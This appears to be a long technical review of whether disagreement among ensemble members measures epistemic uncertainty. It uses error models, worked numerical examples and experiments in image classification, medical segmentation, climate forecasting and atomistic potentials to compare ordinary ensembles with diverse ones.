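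Ordinary ensembles can still lose their disagreement in other ways. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. Several large networks would then resemble several large ensembles, whose averages differ little. To illustrate, Kirsch trained 24 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups of up to 12, and treated each group's average as one member. As the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank and slowly became worse at detecting photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training.

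Kirsch also trained ten-member ensembles of simple networks on handwritten digits. Making the networks wider lowered their disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with little change in accuracy. The AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing still rose slightly, so the ranking did not get worse. But because disagreement was lower overall, a cut-off chosen for narrow networks would miss more unfamiliar images if applied to wide ones. Kirsch notes that the results are consistent with internal averaging but do not prove it.

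The two 2022 studies used convolutional image classifiers. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found even less disagreement among graph neural networks, which handle data such as molecules and road maps by having each node repeatedly combine its own information with that of its neighbours. They trained five-member ensembles on eight datasets, and the members barely disagreed on any of them. In classification, disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum.

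The benefit of using an ensemble was small too. Classification ensembles assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct labels than single networks, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results, and the gain stayed below 3% on data chosen to differ from the training set. The ensemble's probabilistic forecasts of traffic speeds on a road network scored worse than a baseline that made the same forecast everywhere.

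Vieira and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this for predictions about individual nodes. Every member fits the known answers at the training nodes, so the members agree there. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the differences between members cannot grow much in between. For a perfect fit, the total variance over all nodes is at most

(ρ − E) / λ

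where ρ is the average roughness of a member's predictions across the graph, E is the least roughness that can fit the training answers, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. The bound allows more disagreement where neighbouring nodes tend to have different answers. The dataset with this property did have the largest gain among the regression tasks, about 14%.

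Convergence can also affect a single class. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a study of aircraft detection, describes a class with so few training examples that every member confidently rejects it in favour of a competing class. Disagreement about the rare class is then close to zero, even though the members all make the same error when an aircraft of that type appears.

### When the starting weights set the spread

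Young's second theorem concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise in the data, so infinitely many weight settings fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span, and leaves the part of each member's random starting weights outside those directions unchanged. The members therefore agree on the training data, and their differences elsewhere come entirely from their starting weights.

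Let α be the standard deviation of the starting weights, which the theorem takes to be normally distributed and independent. For a new input x, write x⊥ for the part of it that lies outside the span of the training inputs. The variance of the members' predictions is

α² ‖x⊥‖²

If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖x⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this. It is four times too large if the starting weights have twice the prior's spread, and a hundred times too small if they have a tenth of it. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the ensemble's variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

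This result weakens one argument for ordinary ensembles. Jain and Bates found that random seeds accounted for most of the variation in their bootstrap tests, and read this as theoretical support for deep ensembles. But in Young's linear model, the designer's choice of starting weights determines the size of the variation from seeds.

The theorem proves that the variance has the wrong magnitude in this model. But the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the variance still ranks inputs exactly as the posterior variance does. Young's broader conclusion, that disagreement follows the optimisation and not the epistemic uncertainty, seems too strong for uses that depend only on ranking. The correct ranking depends on the prior giving every weight the same spread, and nobody knows whether anything similar holds for deep networks.

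*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) shows how the ranking can also fail. It studies random-feature models, which are networks with a fixed, random hidden layer and a trained output layer. When such a model has more features than training examples, the ensemble's variance equals the expected squared difference between one member and an infinitely wide version of it. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement predicts the benefit of a larger network.

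If the random features are Gaussian, this variance also equals a constant times the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so it ranks inputs correctly. Dern and colleagues prove that this proportionality does not hold for features in general. With six training points and 200 features of a type common in neural networks, the ensemble's variance and the posterior variance had clearly different shapes across the input range.

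Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two regimes, because training usually stops before full convergence and designers tune the starting weights. Neither theorem covers a nonlinear network trained on one noisy dataset.

### Choosing which decisions to review

A reviewer who can check only some of a classifier's decisions wants to see the likely errors first, and many of those errors occur on familiar inputs. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated this task for ensembles of 3 to 50 members. Each member's output was the sum of a signal pointing to the correct label, a random error shared by all members, and noise private to that member. In 40% of cases, the private noise had a standard deviation between one and six times its usual size.

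The simulation kept the ensemble's labels fixed and changed only the order in which cases were reviewed. When only 10% of cases could be reviewed, ranking by Jensen-Shannon disagreement caught a share of the errors that was 13 to 65 percentage points lower than ranking by the entropy of the average prediction did. Ranking by disagreement did worse in all 40 combinations of ensemble size and noise ratio.

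Much of this follows from the shared error in the model, which can change the ensemble's label without making the members disagree. Private noise does make them disagree, but it largely cancels in the average. In a large ensemble, most of the remaining mistakes therefore come from the shared error, while disagreement mostly identifies cases with a lot of private noise, many of which the ensemble gets right.

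Bernardino and Aparicio also asked whether the spread of the members' raw outputs adds anything once the average output is known. It can, because a wide spread suggests that a case belongs to the noisier group, where the average is less reliable. Adding members makes the noisier group easier to recognise, but it also cancels more of the noise that made those cases riskier. For two cases with the same average output, one from each group, they proved that the error probabilities differ by at most

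0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

Here τ₁ and τ₀ are the standard deviations of the private noise in the noisier and ordinary groups, s is the standard deviation of the shared error, and M is the number of members. At the highest noise ratio in the simulations, the bound is 97 percentage points with three members, so it hardly restricts anything, but it falls to about 6 points with 50 members. A score that used the spread according to the theory caught at most 3.7 percentage points more errors than entropy did.

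The bound applies when the ensemble's label comes from the average raw output. The simulations instead averaged the members' probabilities, which can give a different label. Bernardino and Aparicio had fake-video detection in mind but tested no trained detector. How much reliability disagreement loses in practice depends on how much of their error the members share, and the simulation sets this by assumption.

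Tan and colleagues found a much smaller gap in trained networks when they used ensembles to screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. They simulated a human re-examination of the 5% of negative results with the highest uncertainty. This reduced missed cases by 29.1% when they ranked uncertainty using the ensemble's average, and by 26.1% when they used its variance. The ensemble combined two architectures trained on different subsets of the images, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about ordinary ensembles.

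*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon disagreement among five networks as its main score for deciding when to withhold automatic triage. The researchers first calibrated each network's probabilities, which should remove some differences in confidence unrelated to the image. They treat the score as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty but do not claim that it fully separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

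### Where disagreement does help

Disagreement is most useful when members are individually confident but contradict one another, as on ImageNet-O and in the translation example. It was also a better warning than average member entropy in McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts for a warmer climate, where relying only on entropy would have meant trusting some forecasts more even though they had become worse.

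Disagreement can also work well on small-image benchmarks. When Kirsch grouped the 24 CIFAR-10 networks, detection of house numbers worsened only modestly. But Kirsch judged the loss large enough to account for the difference between the best published methods and simple ones based on confidence or entropy. This implies that disagreement among the ungrouped networks was a strong detector.

More recently, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compared disagreement on familiar images from CIFAR-100 with disagreement on unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10. In an ordinary deep ensemble, average disagreement was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images. The paper's new kind of ensemble disagreed less overall but had a slightly higher ratio, 3.4, because its members agreed more closely on familiar images. These are ratios of averages, so they do not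 show how much the disagreement scores for the two sets overlap.

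## Why would added diversity change what disagreement means?

No disagreement score can detect an error that all members share. In an ordinary ensemble, this includes any error that comes from the common architecture, training data or objective. When designers vary one of these, its effect differs between members. This difference raises the disagreement score, but averaging the members' predictions also removes part of the effect from the ensemble's prediction. The score can therefore rise even when the ensemble has become more accurate.

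### An error model

A simple regression model shows how large the change can be. Suppose member m predicts

f_m = t + c + b_m + e_m

where t is the true value and the other three terms are errors:

- The shared error c is the same for every member, however different the designers make them. It might come from mislabelled training examples, or from a relevant measurement that nobody took.
- The design effect b_m comes from the member's architecture, input features or training objective.
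- The seed noise e_m comes from the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Design effects have mean zero over the possible designs and standard deviation β. Seed noise has mean zero over seeds and standard deviation σ. The two are independent, and the model leaves out randomness in the outcome itself. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) uses a similar model for river-flow forecasts, with one term for everything the members share and another for seed noise.

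In an ordinary ensemble, b is the same number for every member, so predictions differ only in their seed noise. The expected spread, measured as the variance with divisor M − 1, is therefore σ² for any number of members M. The error of the average prediction is c + b plus the mean of M seed-noise terms. Its expected square is c² + β² + σ²/M, so averaging reduces only the seed noise.

In a diverse ensemble, each member has its own b, independent of the others. The design effects now contribute to the spread, which becomes β² + σ². They also partly cancel in the average, whose expected squared error is c² + (β² + σ²)/M. The table gives the results for five members when β is 2 and σ is 1.

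| Ensemble | Shared error c | Expected spread | Expected squared error of the average | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Diverse | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Diverse | 3 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose there is no shared error, and a user learns from past cases that the ordinary ensemble's squared error is 4.2 times its spread. If the user keeps this multiplier after switching to the diverse ensemble, they will predict a squared error of 21 when the actual figure is 1.

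A shared error of c = 3 adds 9 to the squared error of both ensembles and changes neither spread. The multiplier for the ordinary ensemble would then be 13.2, which predicts a squared error of 66 for the diverse ensemble when the actual value is 10. The right multiplier therefore depends on c, which no disagreement score can measure.

Individual members are equally accurate in both ensembles, with an expected squared error of 5 when c is zero. As with the Brier score, the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the members' variance, here calculated by dividing by M. The sum is 4.2 + 0.8 for the ordinary ensemble and 1 + 4 for the diverse one. If designers make members more different without changing their average squared error, disagreement must rise by as much as the ensemble's squared error falls. Of two ensembles with equally accurate members, the one with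 more disagreement is therefore more accurate. When people compare two inputs, however, they usually take more disagreement as a sign that the prediction is less accurate.

Most diverse ensembles lie somewhere between the two extremes, because their designs overlap. Two convolutional networks with different numbers of layers, for example, probably have similar design effects. If the correlation between any two members' design effects is ρ, the expected spread is (1 − ρ)β² + σ², and the expected squared error is

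c² + ρβ² + ((1 − ρ)β² + σ²)/M

With c at zero, a correlation of 0.5 gives a spread of 3 and a squared error of 2.6. The correct multiplier is then 0.87, compared with 4.2 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.2 for the fully diverse one.

The training data can be treated as part of an ensemble's design. Members of an ordinary ensemble learn from the same sample, so its accidental features affect them all. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured the variation this leaves out on an artificial regression problem. They drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten had less variance than the full collection because its members differed only in their seeds.

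### Three kinds of failure

The simplest problem occurs when design effects add about the same variance to every input. Suppose an ordinary ensemble predicts house prices, and seed noise gives its predictions an expected variance of 1 for one house and 3 for another. If design effects add 4 to each, the variances become 5 and 7. The order is the same, but a cut-off of 2 now flags both houses instead of only the second. This is a level failure, and a new cut-off might fix it.

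In a small ensemble, even a uniform increase can make the ranking less reliable, because a variance calculated from five predictions is a rough estimate. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from house to house, an ordinary ensemble of five gives the second house the higher score 84% of the time. The diverse ensemble does this only 62% of the time, because the extra variance makes both scores noisier. Adding more members would reduce this problem.

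A ranking failure can occur in an ensemble of any size if design effects vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to the error. Suppose the members' architectures treat large plots of land differently, so the members disagree about the price of a farmhouse, but their errors mostly cancel. None of the members has data on damp, so they all overestimate the price of a damp flat.

| | Farmhouse | Damp flat |
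|---|---|---|
| Shared error c | 0 | 3 |
| Variance of design effects | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of seed noise | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary ensemble: spread | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary ensemble: squared error | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| Diverse ensemble: spread | 5 | 3 |
| Diverse ensemble: squared error | 1 | 9.6 |

The ordinary ensemble's predictions are more spread out for the flat, where its error is also larger. The diverse ensemble's predictions are more spread out for the farmhouse, although its squared error is almost ten times as large for the flat as for the farmhouse. In classification, a member whose loss function makes it unusually confident on certain inputs can distort the ranking of inputs by disagreement in the same way.

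Design effects can also improve the ranking. Unfamiliar inputs may make different designs disagree more and also increase the error they share. Disagreement between designs would then provide a warning that an ordinary ensemble lacks. Which case is more common cannot be determined from the algebra.

The third kind of failure is shared error, c. Adding members or varying their designs does not change c, so if c is 3, the squared error never falls below 9. Which errors are shared depends on what the designers varied. If they varied only the architecture, disagreement still does not reveal errors from the common training data.

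If the members also estimate how noisy the outcome is, the errors they share may be mistaken for noise. Jiménez and colleagues tested an ordinary ensemble of this kind on a function with a section that was hard to learn but had almost no noise. All the members made similar mistakes there, so their disagreement stayed low. Their noise estimates rose instead, and the usual split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would have counted the mistakes as aleatoric.

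### When does spread have the right size?

Spread has the right size if the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Formally, the truth and the members must be exchangeable, which means that swapping the truth with any member would leave their joint distribution unchanged. If members have variance V around a common centre, the truth then has variance V around it too. The average of M members varies around the same centre with variance V/M, so the expected squared difference between the average and the truth is

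V + V/M = (1 + 1/M) V

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) gives this formula for weather forecasts. Forecasters have long used it to judge spread.

Under exchangeability, the truth would typically be as far from the centre as any member is, and the squared error of a five-member ensemble should be 1.2 times its spread. When c is zero, this formula predicts a squared error of 1.2 for the ordinary ensemble and 6 for the diverse one. The actual squared errors are 4.2 and 1. The diverse ensemble's spread is too large because its members scatter around the truth, so the truth is typically closer to the centre than a member is.

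In the error model, this means that a calibrated diverse ensemble must have a specific amount of shared error. The square of the shared error has to equal the spread, which is 5, so c would have to be about 2.24. The ordinary ensemble cannot meet this condition in this example, because its common design effect already adds 4 to the squared error and its spread is only 1. A partly diverse ensemble can meet it. With c at zero and a correlation of 0.625 between design effects, the spread is 2.5 and the squared error is 3, exactly 1.2 times the spread.

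Gallant and Wilson tested an ordinary ensemble against this standard. They trained ten networks from different seeds to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The standard deviation of the errors was about twice what the condition implies at the lowest predicted flows and about four times at the highest. It was 18 times the implied value when rivers rose above their highest level in the training period, although selecting days by observed flow favours days when the forecast was too low. Some of the gap also comes from measurement error and natural randomness, which these networks do not model.

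Spread was much better at ranking the forecasts by error. Removing the tenth of forecasts with the most spread reduced the root-mean-square error of the rest to 29% of its original value. Removing the tenth with the largest actual errors would have reduced it to 14%. Much of the ranking's success came from errors being larger at higher predicted flows, since removing the forecasts with the highest predicted flows reduced it to 35%. No single multiplier could have corrected the size of the spread, because errors grew faster than spread did.

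An ensemble's spread can also match its error because biases cancel. Dirkson and Buehner show that the gap between spread and error combines three biases: in the members' mean, in their variance over all cases, and in how closely they follow one another compared with how closely they follow the truth. In one simulation, the members' variance over all cases was four times that of the truth, yet spread matched squared error on average. When the ensemble predicted something unusual, the truth was typically among the least extreme members, which a check that averages over all inputs would have missed.

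*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for classifiers. It groups the inputs for which an ensemble gives the same distribution of probabilities, then finds how often the answer is "yes" in each group. The ensemble passes if its members' average squared distance from that frequency equals their variance. But this average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the frequency and the members' average, so the ensemble passes whenever its average matches the frequency. If the answer is "yes" 60% of the time, members at 0.5 and 0.7 pass, and so do members at 0.2 and 1. The test can therefore detect a biased average but not a spread of the wrong size.

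Climate scientists have long debated the exchangeability condition because their multi-model ensembles combine models from different research centres. On the truth-centred view, each model equals the truth plus its own independent error, as in the diverse ensemble with c at zero. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) makes a similar assumption, which it says may be optimistic, and divides the variance by the number of models. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, point out that 19 models would then be enough to put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. They reject the truth-centred view because climate models share biases, so their average does not converge to reality as more models are added. The alternative is to treat the truth as statistically indistinguishable from another model. *Understanding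 the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles* found that this fits a later generation of models better, except for large-scale averages. Even this condition may not hold for future predictions. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, argue that shared defects probably make the spread too small. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) instead adds a separate term for the error the models share, which plays the role of c.

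### Does diversity reveal hidden error?

Defenders of diverse ensembles can reply that design effects are a real source of uncertainty. When several designs look equally good on the available data, nobody knows which to trust. An ordinary ensemble uses only one design, and its spread leaves out the risk that this design was a bad choice. In the worked example, this risk accounts for 4 of the 4.2 units of squared error. If there is no shared error, the diverse ensemble's spread of 5 equals the expected squared error of a single member. On this view, the multiplier of 4.2 compensated for error missing from the ordinary ensemble's spread, so it should not apply to a spread that includes that error.

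The numbers support this reply if there is even a little shared error. Suppose a user has no past cases to fit a multiplier from and assumes exchangeability. The predicted squared errors are 1.2 for the ordinary ensemble and 6 for the diverse one. If c is zero, the first is 3.5 times too small and the second is 6 times too large. If c is 3, they are 11 times and 1.7 times too small. The diverse ensemble's prediction is proportionally closer whenever c exceeds about 0.72, which is less than one standard deviation of the seed noise. When c is smaller, the diverse prediction is worse, but it overstates the error, which may be safer than understating it.

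Some evidence from other fields supports the reply. Yokohata, Annan and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles*, compared two multi-model climate ensembles with four that varied the settings of a single model. They ranked each observation by how many members lay above and below it. If the truth behaves like another member, every rank should be equally common. All four single-model ensembles failed this test on sea-level pressure and on one measure of solar radiation, with observations falling outside the ensemble's entire range over much of the globe. The multi-model ensembles were broadly reliable, with a slight tendency towards too much spread. But the test treated each global map as only about ten independent observations, so it could have missed a moderate excess of spread. The members of the single-model ensembles also differed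 in more than their random seed, so these ensembles are an imperfect match for ordinary ones.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. Vieira and colleagues found that the predictions of graph neural networks still agreed on shifted data as their errors grew. On traffic data, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty made better probabilistic forecasts. Young's theorems show that ordinary spread can depend on how training was set up, which is another reason to distrust it as a baseline.

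This evidence shows that ordinary ensembles can have too little spread, but not that spread from any added source is informative. Suppose four members are exactly right and a fifth is always 5 too high. The spread is 5 and the squared error of the average is 1, the same as in the diverse ensemble with no shared error. But this disagreement comes from one faulty member, and removing that member would reduce both numbers to zero. The reply is strongest when all the designs are plausible and about equally good, and weakest when designers add poor models for variety.

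Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This works for the error of a single member, which in the error model is at least as large as the expected spread, but not for the error of a diverse average, which can be much smaller than the spread. People who use disagreement should therefore decide which of these two errors they want to predict.

Researchers could test the two views by training several network designs with several seeds each. They could then build ordinary and diverse ensembles from the same networks, so that the members of both kinds of ensemble would be equally accurate on average. They could also separate the variance between designs from the variance between seeds of the same design.

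Both sides expect total disagreement to rise with diversity, so a higher score would not show which is right. If design effects are mostly unrelated to error, the variance between designs should be about the same for correct and incorrect predictions. Adding this variance to the score would leave AUROC unchanged or lower it, and a multiplier from the ordinary ensemble would greatly overstate the error. If diversity instead reveals hidden error, the variance between designs should be largest where ordinary ensembles agree on a wrong answer. AUROC would then rise, and unadjusted spread would be closer to the actual error. Neither side expects diversity to improve the score for mistakes that every design makes.

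The result may depend on which predictions the researchers use to measure error. In the error model, a design effect counts in full towards the squared error of an ordinary ensemble, but averaging five independent designs leaves only a fifth of its variance. Disagreement between designs should therefore predict the errors of a single design better than those of the diverse average. A fair comparison would test both scores on the same set of predictions, so that both are measured against the same errors.

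## What happens when members differ in architecture, data or loss function?

Few experiments compare a diverse ensemble with an ordinary one while holding everything else fixed. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) comes close, varying only the training data. The task was medical segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, or voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan, as part of a particular organ or as background.

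The experiment used nnU-Net, a popular program that configures and trains segmentation networks automatically. By default, nnU-Net performs five-fold cross-validation. It splits the data into five parts, called folds, and trains five networks, each on four folds, using the remaining fold to estimate that network's accuracy. Since the five networks exist anyway, many researchers average their predictions and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. But each network trains on only 80% of the data, and any two have only 60% of the full dataset in common.

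Kirscher and colleagues checked 14 papers on segmentation uncertainty from 2020 to 2025. Ten used cross-validation members, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble. Only three trained a deep ensemble in the original sense, and one varied the loss function.

### Different training data

To see whether the mislabelling matters, Kirscher and colleagues trained a cross-validation ensemble and an ordinary five-member ensemble, each member of which used the full training set. Both ensembles had the same architecture, training schedule and settings. The data were 19 pelvic MRI scans (GoldAtlas), 89 abdominal CT scans (CURVAS) and 749 photographs of the retina (RIGA), and three to six people had outlined the structures in each dataset. Each table cell lists the cross-validation ensemble's value first and the ordinary ensemble's second, both multiplied by 100.

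| Measure | GoldAtlas | CURVAS | RIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score: overlap with the agreed outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Average calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Correlation of entropy with rater disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |
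| Distance between members' and raters' outlines (lower is better) | 16.2 / 16.8 | 8.8 / 9.2 | 8.2 / 8.6 |

Accuracy was nearly equal, but the ordinary ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets, by statistically significant margins. Calibration was measured on the members' averaged probability, so this result does not test disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

The risk-coverage curve does test disagreement, because Kirscher and colleagues ranked the images by how little the members' outlines overlapped. They conclude that ordinary ensembles detect failures more reliably. That seems too strong, because the differences were 0.2 to 0.4 points and none was statistically significant. Accuracy may also explain part of the difference. On GoldAtlas, the ordinary ensemble's average error was 0.6 points lower, which is more than the whole difference in area under the curve, so its ranking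 may not have been better.

The cross-validation ensemble matched the disagreement between human raters slightly better on CURVAS and RIGA. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that differences between folds partly mimic differences between raters, and they recommend cross-validation ensembles for modelling ambiguity. But disagreement between experts about a boundary is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty, so if fold members match it better, that is a reason not to treat their own disagreement as purely epistemic.

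Unlike the ordinary members, the cross-validation members learn from different data, and from less of it. Less data could by itself worsen calibration. An ensemble of five networks with different seeds, all trained on the same 80% of the data, would separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

Kirscher and colleagues also treat variation between folds as a contaminant of epistemic uncertainty. This is debatable, since Jiménez and colleagues count variation between training sets as part of the uncertainty that ordinary ensembles leave out.

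Results on unfamiliar images were weak. The test images came from another hospital site (GoldAtlas), patients with cysts that distort the organs' outlines (CURVAS) and another eye centre (RIGA). The ordinary ensemble detected failures better on GoldAtlas and CURVAS, and the cross-validation ensemble did better on RIGA, but no difference was significant. The GoldAtlas test had only four patients. The ordinary ensemble was still slightly better calibrated near organ boundaries on all three datasets.

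### Different loss functions

Buddenkotte, Escudero Sanchez and colleagues (2022) varied the loss function in *Calibrating Ensembles for Scalable Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning-based Medical Segmentation*, the only paper in the audit to do so. They trained members to make different kinds of mistake. Some marked anything that might be a tumour, others marked only what was nearly certain, and the rest fell in between.

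Suppose measurements from two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A measurement of 0.5 then belongs to the upper class with probability 0.73. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier switches at 0, so networks that differ only in their seeds all switch close to 0 and agree that 0.5 belongs to the upper class. Members with different losses switch at different points, so with suitable weights, 73% of the vote at 0.5 can go to the upper class, which matches the probability.

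Each member gives a definite answer, so its own entropy is zero, and the Jensen-Shannon disagreement at 0.5 equals the entropy of the weighted vote, 0.58 nats. This disagreement is entirely aleatoric, because the two curves are fully known in this example and there is nothing left to learn. The usual convention would nonetheless call all of it epistemic.

Using CT scans of ovarian cancer and kidney tumours, Buddenkotte and colleagues compared an ensemble built from seven loss settings with one of seven networks that shared a single setting and differed in their random seeds. On new scans, the varied ensemble's predictions were closer to the observed frequency of disease for all three types of lesion. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the different losses, because the researchers also fitted the varied members' voting weights to the training data, while the single-setting ensemble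 used a plain average.

More unusually, the paper also measures how often all the members were wrong together. Of the voxels that every varied member marked as kidney tumour, 98.1% were tumour, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary ensemble. For disease in the omentum, a fold of tissue in the abdomen, the figures were 91.6% and 75.9%. (The paper's table appears to swap the two ensembles' column headings, so these figures follow its text.) Unanimous false alarms were therefore rarer, though some of this is almost automatic, because pushing members towards opposite extremes leaves fewer voxels on which they all agree. The varied members still all missed the same 24.5% of omental disease, only slightly less than the 27.6% missed by every ordinary member.

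### Different programs for the same brain scan

Members can also be separate pieces of software. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, combined programs that outline the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Of the five programs they began with, two were neural networks and three matched a scan to atlases of already labelled brains. Their developers had also used different groups of patients, including people with epilepsy for one program and people with Alzheimer's disease for others. The main tests used only three of the programs (InnerEye, FastSurfer and HippoSeg), because that set was as accurate as all five and needed much less computation.

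The researchers compared three scores: the entropy of the average prediction, Jensen-Shannon disagreement and variance. They combined each score over the region around the hippocampus and flagged the cases above a cut-off. The scans came from 59 people in two dementia datasets and one epilepsy dataset. For each dataset, they used 30% of the cases to choose the cut-off and the rest to test it.

Entropy tracked errors best. It caught 92% of the outlines that overlapped poorly with the expert's, and 44% of the cases it flagged were real failures. Variance and Jensen-Shannon disagreement each caught 83%, and about 35% of their flags were real. The gap was wider for outlines whose boundary was more than 2.5 mm off by a standard measure, where entropy caught 89% of failures and the two disagreement scores caught 56%. Entropy caught more failures partly because it flagged more cases overall, 35%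 against about 26%, but a larger share of its flags were also correct.

There were only about 83 hippocampi in the test cases, so one or two failures could explain the difference for poor overlap. Still, entropy beat disagreement with these very different programs, as it usually does with ordinary ensembles. Part of the reason may be that the programs differ in how confident they usually are. FastSurfer's expected calibration error was about 0.16 and HippoSeg's about 0.05, so some of their disagreement probably reflects their usual confidence levels rather than the scan. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues did not train an ordinary ensemble, so their results don't show whether one would have done better or worse.

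Another experiment tested how the scores respond to poor images. It used a public dataset of scans from healthy adults who lay still, nodded five times or nodded ten times. Neuroradiologists had rated each scan as good, medium or clinically unusable. All three scores tended to rise as quality fell, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.36 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship). Unusable scans scored significantly higher than medium ones, but medium scans did not score significantly higher than good ones. No expert had outlined the hippocampus in these scans, so the experiment could not show whether the segmentations got worse.

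Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues decline to call this disagreement epistemic or aleatoric. Blur from head movement causes aleatoric uncertainty by removing information from the image, but it also makes the scan unlike the training data, and each program may respond to that differently.

They also expected more disagreement in patients with Alzheimer's disease, because some programs handle a shrunken hippocampus better than others. This would be a design effect that depends on the input. The evidence for it was thin, since no single uncertainty score separated patients from healthy people better than hippocampal volume did. However, adding all the scores together raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87.

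### Different architectures in regression

Older work on mixed designs mostly measured the quality of the average prediction. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) varied hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) as well as seeds in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, and improved on ordinary ensembles in image classification. Abe and colleagues found that mixed-architecture ensembles were no more robust than their accuracy on familiar images predicted. Neither result shows whether the spread between different designs is the right size or ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty.

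*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares an ordinary ensemble with one whose members have slightly different architectures. Each ensemble produces intervals that should contain a vehicle's true path 95% of the time. The ordinary ensemble's intervals contained it 25.2% of the time, and the mixed ensemble's 42.4%. The mixed ensemble also had a lower calibration error (0.08 versus 0.25) and a lower average position error (0.58 versus 0.65).

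The mixed members also differed in capacity, so the paper does not attribute the improvement to architecture alone. Coverage has another weakness as a test, because almost any extra spread increases it, even spread on the wrong inputs. Both ensembles remained far too confident, partly because their intervals did not include the randomness in how vehicles move.

Researchers have run larger tests in chemistry on interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They train neural potentials on results from density functional theory (DFT), a slow, approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, and usually measure the potentials' errors against DFT too.

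Musielewicz, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials*, built three diverse ensembles for molecules on catalyst surfaces. The first had 11 members of several architectures. The second had 10 members with the same architecture, each trained on a random 66% of the data. The third had six members of different sizes. All three were used to predict the errors of the same fixed network, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

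The researchers used about 25,000 familiar cases to convert each ensemble's variance into an expected error, then tested the conversion on about 25,000 unfamiliar ones. They sorted the test cases into 20 groups by expected error and checked how well each group's actual errors matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, mixed architectures scored 0.905, data subsets 0.870 and different sizes 0.849. But all three understated the errors. The errors divided by their predicted sizes should have a variance of 1, but the confidence intervals for that variance ran from about 1.4 to 2.6. A score based on distance from the training examples, which used no ensemble, matched the errors better, at 0.952.

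It is less clear which ensemble ranked cases best. Musielewicz and colleagues report a rank correlation between variance and error of 0.585 for data subsets and 0.453 for mixed architectures. But judging by the calibration figures beside them, the first correlation uses variance averaged over the whole simulation, while the second uses only the variance at the simulation's starting point.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, reused large potentials that other groups had trained. For each arrangement of atoms, they found the largest deviation of each model's predicted forces from the average on any atom, then combined these deviations into one score. With equal weights, the score's rank correlation with the true error peaked at 0.82 with six models and fell as they added less accurate ones. Weighting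 each model by its accuracy raised the peak to 0.87, with 11 models. Adding weak members for variety can therefore worsen the ranking, as a single faulty member did in the earlier example, though weighting by accuracy helps.

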